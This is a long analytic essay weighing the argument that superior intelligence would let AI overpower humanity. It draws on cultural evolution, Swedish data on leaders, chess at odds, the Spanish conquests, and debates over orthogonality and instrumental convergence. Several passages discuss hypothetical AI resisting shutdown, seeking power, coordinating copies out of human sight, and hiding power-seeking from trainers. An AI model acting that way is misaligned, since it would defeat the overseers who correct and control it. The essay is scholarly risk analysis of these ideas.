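Lost explorers are the favourite example. According to *Joseph Henrich*, Metacast's listing for an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, marooned Europeans regularly starved where foragers had thrived for thousands of years. The explorers presumably had brains as good as the foragers', but they didn't know what to eat there or how to prepare it.

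The timing of human success also supports Henrich's view. Commenters on the forum post about chimpanzees note that our species is about 200,000 years old, while farming is about 12,000 years old and writing perhaps 5,000. For most of that time people had roughly the brains they have now but far less power, including over other animals. Another commenter warns against making early humans sound too much like apes, since they already depended on cooking and other techniques that each generation had to teach the next.

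*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on the question. Children too young for school should do better than apes at everything if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly at social tasks if humans have a special talent for culture. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. None had seen the tests before, and each participant's testing took three to five hours over several days.

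The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as following a reward as it moved between hiding places. The social tasks covered communication, learning from a demonstration and working out what someone else saw or intended. These were the average proportions of correct responses, overall and on some of the individual tasks:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
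| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. The cultural explanation predicted this pattern. The most striking difference was in learning from a demonstration, the skill a species would most need to accumulate techniques.

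The social result depends heavily on that one skill, which the researchers tested with only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The demonstrator was also human, which may have helped the children, although Herrmann and colleagues say earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that this mattered.

The tie on physical tasks is also hard to interpret. The children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compares early abilities more than fully developed ones. The children did better on three of the four tasks about causes, and the researchers allow that the special human ability may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to general intelligence, the explanation they set out to test their own against.

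It is also unclear how finely the tests measure intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. Either monkeys and apes are more alike than most people think, or the tests miss real differences, in which case they may also have missed some between chimpanzees and children.

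Social skill is not enough to build a civilisation either. Dogs have not built one, even though they do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, as Herrmann and colleagues mention.

### Could AI have culture too?

If Henrich is right, the first premise of the short argument is false as people usually understand it. A single human dropped in a forest is not much more powerful than a chimpanzee, and may well be less powerful. But a capacity for culture is a cognitive ability. A child who learns from a demonstration that baffles nine in ten chimpanzees has a large mental advantage, even if IQ tests don't measure it. Bostrom anticipates this reply in his talk when he calls technology the immediate cause of human success and small changes in the mind the ultimate cause. The second species argument survives if "more intelligent" includes being better at learning from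 others and building on what they know.

AI systems may turn out to be very good at acquiring and passing on knowledge. Language models already train on more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. Humans pass on knowledge slowly because their brains are small, their lives are short and every child has to start again. Software need not have these limits. If one AI system learned something useful, developers could copy the whole system. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AI systems to be important in the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

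Humans already have culture, which complicates this view. Commenters on the forum post point out that humans accumulate a great deal of knowledge while chimpanzees accumulate hardly any, but AI might only accumulate it faster than humans do. Chimpanzees cannot read our books, but people can often use what a machine has discovered, which should keep humans and machines closer in capability. This protection would weaken if machines kept their discoveries secret or made them too quickly for anyone to follow.

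Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the cultural explanation themselves. To show that a small difference can matter among humans, they point out that groups which had spent somewhat longer accumulating technology had guns when others did not. Those groups differed in what they knew, and the difference would have been just as deadly if everyone on both sides had been equally clever.

### Losing control without being hated

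The comparison with animals does support Hawking's point about malice and competence by showing that a weaker party can lose control to a stronger one that bears it no ill will. Gorillas lost control of their future because humans wanted land and other things and were able to take them, not because people set out to ruin gorillas. Many people are fond of gorillas, and some work hard to save the great apes from extinction, but the apes have no say in whether that work continues.

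But evolution gave humans needs and ambitions that gorillas had no influence over. People, as Carlsmith points out, build AI systems themselves. They can test a system before relying on it and try to shape what it wants, though they may do both badly. The gorillas' experience is therefore a poor guide to how often a large gap would lead to displacement if the weaker side had designed the stronger one.

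Russell also does not think that the gap alone makes an agent a threat. He writes that if we had only unease about superior intelligence to guide us, the only plausible response would be to stop developing general-purpose AI, which he considers unlikely and undesirable. He argues instead that better AI might be bad because of the objectives people give to machines. His example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. Russell proposes to build machines that remain beneficial however capable they become, which would be impossible if intelligence alone made them a threat.

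Still, people don't need proof of hostility to take precautions. Ngo borrows another comparison from Russell, in which people receive a message from space saying that aliens will land on Earth within the next century. The message might be a hoax and the aliens might be friendly, but it would be strange not to prepare.

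## The view that power comes from institutions and numbers, not from individual intelligence

Humans may dominate other animals because of some mental advantage, but the most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful. This is Patel's main argument against equating intelligence with power. He grants that leaders such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are clever and very competent, but people who worry about superintelligence are not imagining a more extreme version of Trump.

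Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. A president's orders move armies because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. The same person giving the same orders as a private citizen would move nobody. Patel suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because they isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. A Go player doesn't need anyone's permission to place a stone. (Diplomacy is an odd example, since its players win largely by persuading one another.)

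He argues that companies are making AI more intelligent by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks has little to do with power. He does not deny that an AI system could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

Patel thinks intelligence benefits whole societies more than individuals. He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. The proposed reason is that intelligence also benefits other people, because people in smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, became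 the leading industrial power.

The national correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Rich countries can afford the schools, food and medicine that raise test scores, so part of the correlation probably comes from wealth raising IQ, and researchers dispute many of the national IQ estimates. But Trevithick's case doesn't depend on those estimates. An inventor usually receives only a small part of what an invention is worth to everyone else.

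### What one clever person can do

Grace reaches a similar conclusion by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from his society's accumulated knowledge, as Henrich's account of culture would predict, and also from its banks, markets and communications. Grace finds that even among people who share these advantages, geniuses live much like everyone else. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high test scores, is not a major force in the world.

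If Grace is right, many predictions about AI compare one machine with one person when they should compare the machine with a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann might shorten such a project, but there is little reason to expect it to design better weapons by itself. Similarly, someone twice as clever as anybody else would earn more money and buy a larger share of existing technology, rather than get technology twice as good.

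This kind of power also depends on what other people allow. A person can own property, vote, take a job and save the wages, but an AI system may have none of these rights, and the money it earns may go to its owner. Employers who cannot check what a system wants have a reason to prefer a less able worker whom they trust. Grace therefore questions the assumption that a lead in intelligence will eventually overcome a lead in everything else. If Charlotte is cleverer than David, but David has more money and allies, Grace knows of no reason to expect Charlotte to end up in control.

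One possible reason is that intelligence helps a person acquire money and allies, but not the other way around. However, David can use his money to hire Charlotte, much as governments hire physicists. She will stay only if she can't find a better use for her talent than working for pay, and a larger gap in intelligence might give her one.

### Plans that depend on other people

A clever plan can also fail because the people needed to carry it out misunderstand it, resist it or lie about how it is going. Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) calls these problems "friction", a term from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Its main example is the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely alone, relying on his secret services to tell him how Ukrainians would respond. Informants misled spies, spies misled officers, and the officers told Putin what he wanted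 to hear. Elkus notes that in most stories of AI takeover, only the humans suffer from friction. The machine in these stories has no body and depends on people for every physical act, yet its bribes always work and its agents never cheat it.

This view is a good objection to takeover plots that need many human accomplices. It is less reassuring about harm, because doing damage usually takes less cooperation than governing does. The invasion of Ukraine did not give Putin the quick victory he wanted, but it still killed a great many people.

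Similar obstacles may slow AI's effects on the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on improvements in the technology. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety testing. They favour studying how to make testing faster, instead of assuming that existing procedures should never change or that a superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They say that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics make the latter assumption.

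In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan reject the second species argument's treatment of AI as something like a separate species. They group AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but remained technologies that people used.

The bottlenecks in their medical example slow down only people who obey the rules. A company can't sell a drug without trials, but someone who wanted to release a dangerous virus wouldn't seek approval first. Slow institutions are therefore better evidence that AI's benefits will arrive gradually than that its dangers will. Kapoor and colleagues seem aware of this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central.

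### Chief executives and politicians

Patel and Grace rely mostly on impressions of who holds power, but Sweden has unusually good data. Military service was compulsory for Swedish men, so nearly all of them took an intelligence test at about 18, before they held any position of power. Psychologists also interviewed conscripts to assess qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Researchers later matched the results with records of jobs, elections and pay.

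In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used data on 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom about 26,000 became chief executives. The median chief executive of a company with more than $1.3 billion in assets had scored higher than 83% of the population on an intelligence test and higher than 92% in an assessment by psychologists, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives had scored in the top 5% on the intelligence test.

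Patel suggests that extreme power may be even less correlated with abstract intelligence than with height. Among Swedish men, however, intelligence counted for more than height in becoming a chief executive. Adams and colleagues estimated weights of 58% for personality, 31% for intelligence and 12% for height. Still, although height has little to do with the work, ten extra centimetres counted for about as much as nine extra IQ points.

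High scores were also far from enough to make someone a large-company chief executive. For every such executive, more than 100 men in corporate management had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive of a large company. These men were already in management, which makes it harder to argue that the most able men wanted to do something else. The traits also explain little of the executives' higher pay. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after adjustment for all three traits. On the logarithmic scale that Adams and colleagues use, the traits account for a tenth of the difference.

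Politicians show a similar pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, studied candidates for Swedish municipal councils and the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won office. The intelligence scores cover only the men born between 1951 and 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the population average and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 IQ points. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers compared politicians with their brothers, so family background does not fully explain it.

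Intelligence evidently helps people win office, but the most intelligent professions are not the most powerful. These are average scores from 2011, on a scale from 1 to 9 where the population average is a little over 5:

| | Intelligence | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
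| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Mayors rank lowest for intelligence in this table, yet Dal Bó and colleagues report that Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) reports a similar pattern for income. In a sample of 59,000 Swedish men, intelligence rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to intelligence.

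These studies cannot distinguish a very bright man from someone like John von Neumann, because the highest score on their nine-point scale covers the most intelligent 4% of men. They also include only men in one rich, well-governed country, where politicians and managers need other people's consent. Intelligence might matter more, or less, where people take power by force.

### When cleverness puts followers off

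If power depends on other people's cooperation, a very large lead in intelligence could even be a handicap. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader who is cleverer than the group has fewer rivals able to find fault with the leader's ideas, but also fewer followers able to understand them. He calculated that the best balance is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average.

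Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the prediction on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and had intelligence scores for 171 of the managers. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how often each manager behaved in ways people associate with good leadership, such as setting out a strategy or helping others do their work. Given the likely ability of the people being led, the researchers expected ratings to peak at an IQ of about 124, but the actual peak was at about 120. By 128, higher IQs went with lower ratings.

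The study measured how well managers were thought to lead by the people around them, not how well they led. Antonakis and colleagues mention that more brilliant American presidents tend to perform better in office, although the brightest have won by the narrowest margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand." The sample is also small for detecting a curved relationship between intelligence and ratings, and intelligence explained only a few per cent of the differences in ratings.

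The most important part of Simonton's theory for the gap argument is its assumption that clever leaders do not simplify what they say, because simplifying would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If a leader could explain things in a way that satisfied everybody, the penalty for being too clever would disappear, and extra intelligence would help less and less but never become a disadvantage. A much more capable agent might be very good at explaining itself simply, since judging what a listener can follow is also a cognitive skill.

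### Why human scores say little about a larger gap

None of these results can be extended to an agent far beyond the human range, because IQ scores only rank people against each other. A score of 130 means that about 98% of people score lower, not that someone has twice the ability of a person who scores 65. A score of 400 would be 20 standard deviations above average, and because nobody scores anywhere near that, it doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability.

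Extrapolating these results to a superintelligence gives absurd answers. Grace's higher earnings figure is $18,500 for 30 extra IQ points. If the relationship were linear, an agent 300 points above average would earn $185,000 more than the average person, an advantage similar to a dentist's. If leadership ratings kept falling as intelligence rose, the same agent would be a worse manager than any human.

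A factor can matter little over a small range and a great deal over a larger one. Differences in height among Swedish men rarely decide who wins a fight, but being ten metres tall would. The most intelligent men in the Swedish data were also limited, like everyone else, to one body, one lifetime and one meeting at a time.

Grace anticipates the objection that humans are too alike for comparisons among them to be informative, and answers it with chess, where Elo ratings predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, and the difference between an amateur and someone making random moves at between 400 and 2,800, a range Grace says comes from guesses on a chess forum. Computers took about four decades to cross the human range,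 from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

This is a good argument that the human range is wide compared with what lies below it, but the gap argument concerns how far ability can extend beyond that range. In chess, ability turned out to extend far above the human range, and a modern engine on an ordinary computer now beats any human in an even game.

### Chess with missing pieces

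A clever opponent of a powerful institution, however, starts at a disadvantage, because the institution already has the money, the weapons and the people. In chess, we can test how much skill can make up for such a disadvantage by having the stronger player start without one of their pieces.

In 2007 the engine Rybka started each of eight games a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and won 5½–2½. In 2020 another engine, Komodo, started a knight down against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1. Both engines were much stronger than their opponents in an even game, but Komodo's advantage was not enough to make up for the missing knight.

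Versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained specifically to play with a piece missing have since done much better against grandmasters at knight odds, especially in fast games. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it starts a knight down, it rates every position as losing and has little basis for choosing among them. An engine trained for these games learns to keep the position complicated, where a human is likely to go wrong. A side that starts at a disadvantage can therefore overcome a larger one than its general strength would suggest if it understands its opponent's mistakes, especially when the opponent has little time to think.

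Skill still cannot make up for every disadvantage. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time should beat even a perfect player. Chess probably overstates what intelligence can do elsewhere, because both players can see the whole board and their pieces always move as directed. But it also understates what intelligence can do, because players cannot recruit their opponent's pieces. In politics and war, people who start with few resources often win by acquiring other people's.

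### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the standard examples of a few people defeating millions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Writers on AI sometimes use these cases to show how a small group with superior planning could take over a much larger society.

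Both men were cunning, but they also had a great deal else on their side:

- **Allies.** Tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought in the final siege of the capital.
- **Disease.** Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor within months. An epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father a few years before Pizarro arrived.
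- **Weapons.** The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, guns and horses, none of which their opponents had met before.
- **Civil war.** Atahualpa had only just defeated his half-brother in a war over the succession, and many of his subjects hated him.

Cortés's advantages all came together, so it is hard to say how much of his success was due to cunning. An episode in 1520 separates them a little. The governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a Spanish force to arrest Cortés. Narváez had the same weapons and the same resistance to disease, and his men outnumbered those with Cortés by about three to one. Cortés bribed some of them, attacked at night in the rain, captured Narváez and took most of the defeated men into his own army. Eight years later Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, where he found no great empire to divide and no useful allies, and only four of the men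 survived.

The comparison suggests that cunning mattered a good deal, since it overcame a threefold advantage in numbers. But steel and gunpowder alone were not enough, and the famous conquerors stand out partly because other expeditions, like the one to Florida, failed. Without his allies, Cortés would very probably have failed too. The Aztecs had already driven him out of their capital once, and he suffered heavy losses.

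The conquests support Patel's view that power comes from getting many people to act together. They also show that an outsider can gain that power without earning anyone's trust, by seizing control of an institution that concentrates authority in one place. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him after Pizarro took him prisoner, and they brought Pizarro a roomful of gold on Atahualpa's orders.

### Machines as the collective

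When Patel's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that AI systems could form a capable society as well as being clever individuals. Clever people need others because one person understands physics, another understands voters and a third has the loyalty of troops. One AI system might understand both physics and voters, and its developers can run as many copies as their computers allow. The reader argues that if thousands of nearly identical copies shared a goal that people did not, they could cooperate in ways that humans would struggle to stop or even notice.

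Grace accepts much of this view, and expects superhuman AI to be better than people at both coordinating and absorbing knowledge. Grace thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking the machines do in total and how much of it serves their own ends. AI systems that were together slightly more capable than John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

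Patel himself expects power to come from collectives. He predicts that automated companies will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and that no single AI will outthink the rest of the world. This danger differs from that of a lone mastermind, but it is not obviously smaller. By his own account, inventors like Trevithick helped Britain set up a global empire and outcompete many weaker states, which lost their independence without any single brilliant person defeating them.

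The best evidence that people can live with a more capable collective is that they already live with corporations. Grace rewrites the standard argument about AI so that it applies to corporations, which can do far more than any individual and often pursue goals that are bad for the public. That version implies catastrophe, yet corporations have caused serious problems without taking control of the future from everyone else. Grace concedes that this may be because corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist. A company staffed by copies of one AI system would have no such employees, so anyone who wanted the same protection would have to build it another way.

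## The view that motive, not ability, makes an adversary

A group of AI systems, however powerful, would need a motive to turn on people. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligent machines overlook this. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares their fear to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

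Pinker argues that human intelligence came from natural selection, which is a competition, so our ability to reason comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources. He says engineers could just as well design a machine that thinks like a shmoo, a blobby creature in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which Pinker complained that stories of robot takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

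The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They liken intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so the example separates motive from ability better than a comparison between species would.

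A clever agent, then, need not want to dominate anyone, but the machines people build still might. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, which assumes that we know how to set them. Amodei describes training an AI model as more like growing something than building it, and says that models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they train on. A machine could acquire an ambition that evolved in people that way, even though it never had to compete for food or mates.

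Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* draws a more reassuring comparison between AI systems and domestic animals. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, and customers want friendly, cooperative ones, so selection mostly works against selfishness. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that gaining power often helps a system get results that its trainers reward, so punishing the power-seeking they notice might teach it to seek power more discreetly. Breeders would likewise struggle to select against aggression that dogs hid from them.

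### Intelligence guarantees neither hostility nor goodwill

Pinker's premise that being clever is not the same as wanting something is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who fear AI use to reach the opposite conclusion. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). If so, a superintelligence might want to cure diseases, calculate digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible.

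The thesis implies that greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine want to conquer us, but would not make it kind either.

The thesis also doesn't establish how likely any combination of intelligence and goals is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend only the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, then write as if they had shown that it probably would. Pinker makes a similar mistake when he writes that a designed system could "just as easily" be altruistic. The odds depend on how people build and train the system, so neither side can work them out from the meaning of "intelligence".

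Pinker also thinks it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet foolish enough to cause havoc by taking an order too literally, since grasping what people mean is part of intelligence. This is a good point about understanding, but it is in tension with his first argument. If wanting is separate from thinking, a machine could understand perfectly what its makers meant and still not want it.

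In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined a machine that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test more treatments. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested giving people tumours it refused, saying its goal would be to save lives without creating needless harm. The answer is decent evidence that such models won't misread instructions in the crude way Russell described. It is weaker evidence about motive, because what a model says it would do may differ from what it does in tests.

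### Would a superintelligence question its own goals?

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, and they illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, yet would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They argue that a program able to reason about its power supply could also question its goal. If it could do neither, its intelligence alone would not make it a threat to humanity, though people could still design or use it badly.

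Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider such thoughts and reject them, because its present goal is the only standard it has for judging other goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips would result from each choice. It would switch only in unusual cases, such as if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it came across unless the first machine became a conservationist, and offered it a huge number of paperclips if it agreed. On this account, the argument requires only the intelligence to find means to an end. Häggström leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that might change this conclusion.

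His reply is convincing for a machine with one clear final goal. People rarely have one, and Häggström attributes our changes of heart partly to confusion about what we want. A machine with several vague and conflicting aims might be just as confused, so reflection could change it greatly, for better or worse. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

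### Why very different goals may call for the same means

An agent without malice might still harm people in order to survive or to keep hold of resources. The general form of that argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put it forward in 2008 and Bostrom developed it in 2012. It goes roughly like this:

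1. An agent has a final goal, which could be almost anything.
2. Some means help with nearly every goal, such as staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, thinking better and acquiring technology and resources.
3. An agent that plans well will notice this.
4. It will therefore probably pursue those means, even if nobody gave it an instinct to do so.
5. People could switch it off, change its goal or use resources it wants, so it may have reason to act against them.

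This argument directly answers Pinker, Zador and LeCun because it doesn't depend on evolution. Russell summarizes it as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot that wanted only to fetch coffee would still have a reason to survive, even without testosterone or a fear of death.

A toy example shows how planning can lead an agent to choose power even if it doesn't care about power. The agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to three possible final outcomes, and once inside the agent can take whichever it likes. The second leads only to a fourth. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw its values for the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Leaving ties aside, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so the favourite is behind the first door with probability 3/4. With 99 outcomes behind the first door, the probability would be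 99%.

Being switched off is like the second door, since it leaves an agent with only one future. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version. They showed that if the rewards in any assignment of rewards to outcomes are rearranged in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting assignments favour keeping options open as favour closing them.

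### From keeping options open to doing harm

An agent that prefers the first door hasn't hurt anyone yet. Several more things would have to be true before it did:

- Its values are something like a random draw, although people trained it for a purpose.
- Harming or overpowering people opens more options for it than it closes.
- Those options are worth the effort and the risk of failure.
- Nothing else it cares about rules out the harm.
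- It can't do better by striking a deal.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the first of these but finds that the rest don't follow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the acts are. When one choice leads to another, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, as with the doors. He also finds that Sia will often tend to preserve her desires, and that she leans towards acts that leave less to chance. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology.

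An agent could favour having more choices without favouring staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more decisions, most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. A future without humans might also contain fewer choices, since other people tend to force decisions on us.

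Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. In the toy example, suppose the agent's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and going through the first door reduces the value of the outcome by 0.25. The probability that the agent chooses that door then falls from 75% to about 50%, which removes the bias toward it.

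Thorstad's related objection is that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The money would help with many of his goals, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that the case for existential risk needs the third claim, but that most of the arguments support only the first.

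He also doubts that we can learn much about an agent's behaviour by counting outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. Most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, by the same reasoning that led us to expect them to resist being switched off. The danger is easy to fix if they would, but if they would instead see one night of counting sheep as much like another, the number of outcomes doesn't determine their choice. The toy example has the same weakness. If the agent values the three outcomes behind the first door equally, they count as one outcome, and the probability that it chooses that door drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

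This criticism is strong against anyone who uses the theorems to forecast what real systems will do. It is less reassuring as a guide to policy, because Thorstad and Gallow mostly show that an argument for danger is incomplete. Tarsney (2025) defends part of that argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of results, or of probabilities of results. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful one. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

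Tarsney also proves a limit. Many real choices give an agent some options and take away others, and in those cases nobody can predict what it will choose without knowing something about its goals. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants a chance at the few good ones.

One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever topping they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes a contest only when agents want different things and won't give way.

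### Amodei's middle position

Amodei accepts much of this criticism but is still worried. He argues that people who think AI will inevitably seek power mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and assume that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complicated, with humanlike personalities that training selects and adjusts. He doesn't think first principles show that dangerous goals are even probable.

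Amodei's own argument does not assume any particular motive. He argues that AI models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of this behaviour will be persistent, coherent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might decide that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players, or simply turn out paranoid or violent. Few of these are power-seeking in Omohundro's sense. Amodei compares them to what goes wrong in people, since most people learn not to hurt others but some still do terrible harm.

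Human society survives its murderers because each is one person among many who would stop him. The same protection may not hold against AI systems. Amodei points out that systems across the industry are trained in similar ways, and that many may derive from a few base models, so whatever goes wrong in one could go wrong in many at once.

This position is harder to refute than the convergence argument, because ruling out one way an agent could develop a bad motive leaves the others open. It is also harder to test, because nearly any odd behaviour seems to support it and Amodei doesn't estimate how often such behaviour leads to a sustained attempt to do harm. He thinks the risk is real and the odds of overcoming it are good, and an argument of this kind can't support a much stronger conclusion.

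### Gifted humans have the same reasons

Nothing in the convergence argument is specific to machines. Stephen Hawking had to stay alive to do physics, and more money and influence would have helped him with almost anything he wanted. If the argument shows that a superintelligence has a reason to seek power, it shows that all humans have one too, gifted or not. A wider gap in intelligence therefore doesn't supply the motive, though it can change whether acting on that motive would succeed.

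The two doors show how much that matters. Suppose the first door now stands for seizing power. If the attempt succeeds, the agent can choose among three outcomes, and if it fails, the agent gets nothing. The second door stands for leaving power alone and leads to one outcome, as before. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4 on average, and the probability that an agent with random values makes the attempt is 3/4 times its chance of success. For agents with the same values, raising that chance from 1% to 90% raises the share who try from less than one in a hundred to about two in three.

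Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion without the invented numbers. He thinks convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt an agent with almost any goal. In his view, it predicts little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet private life.

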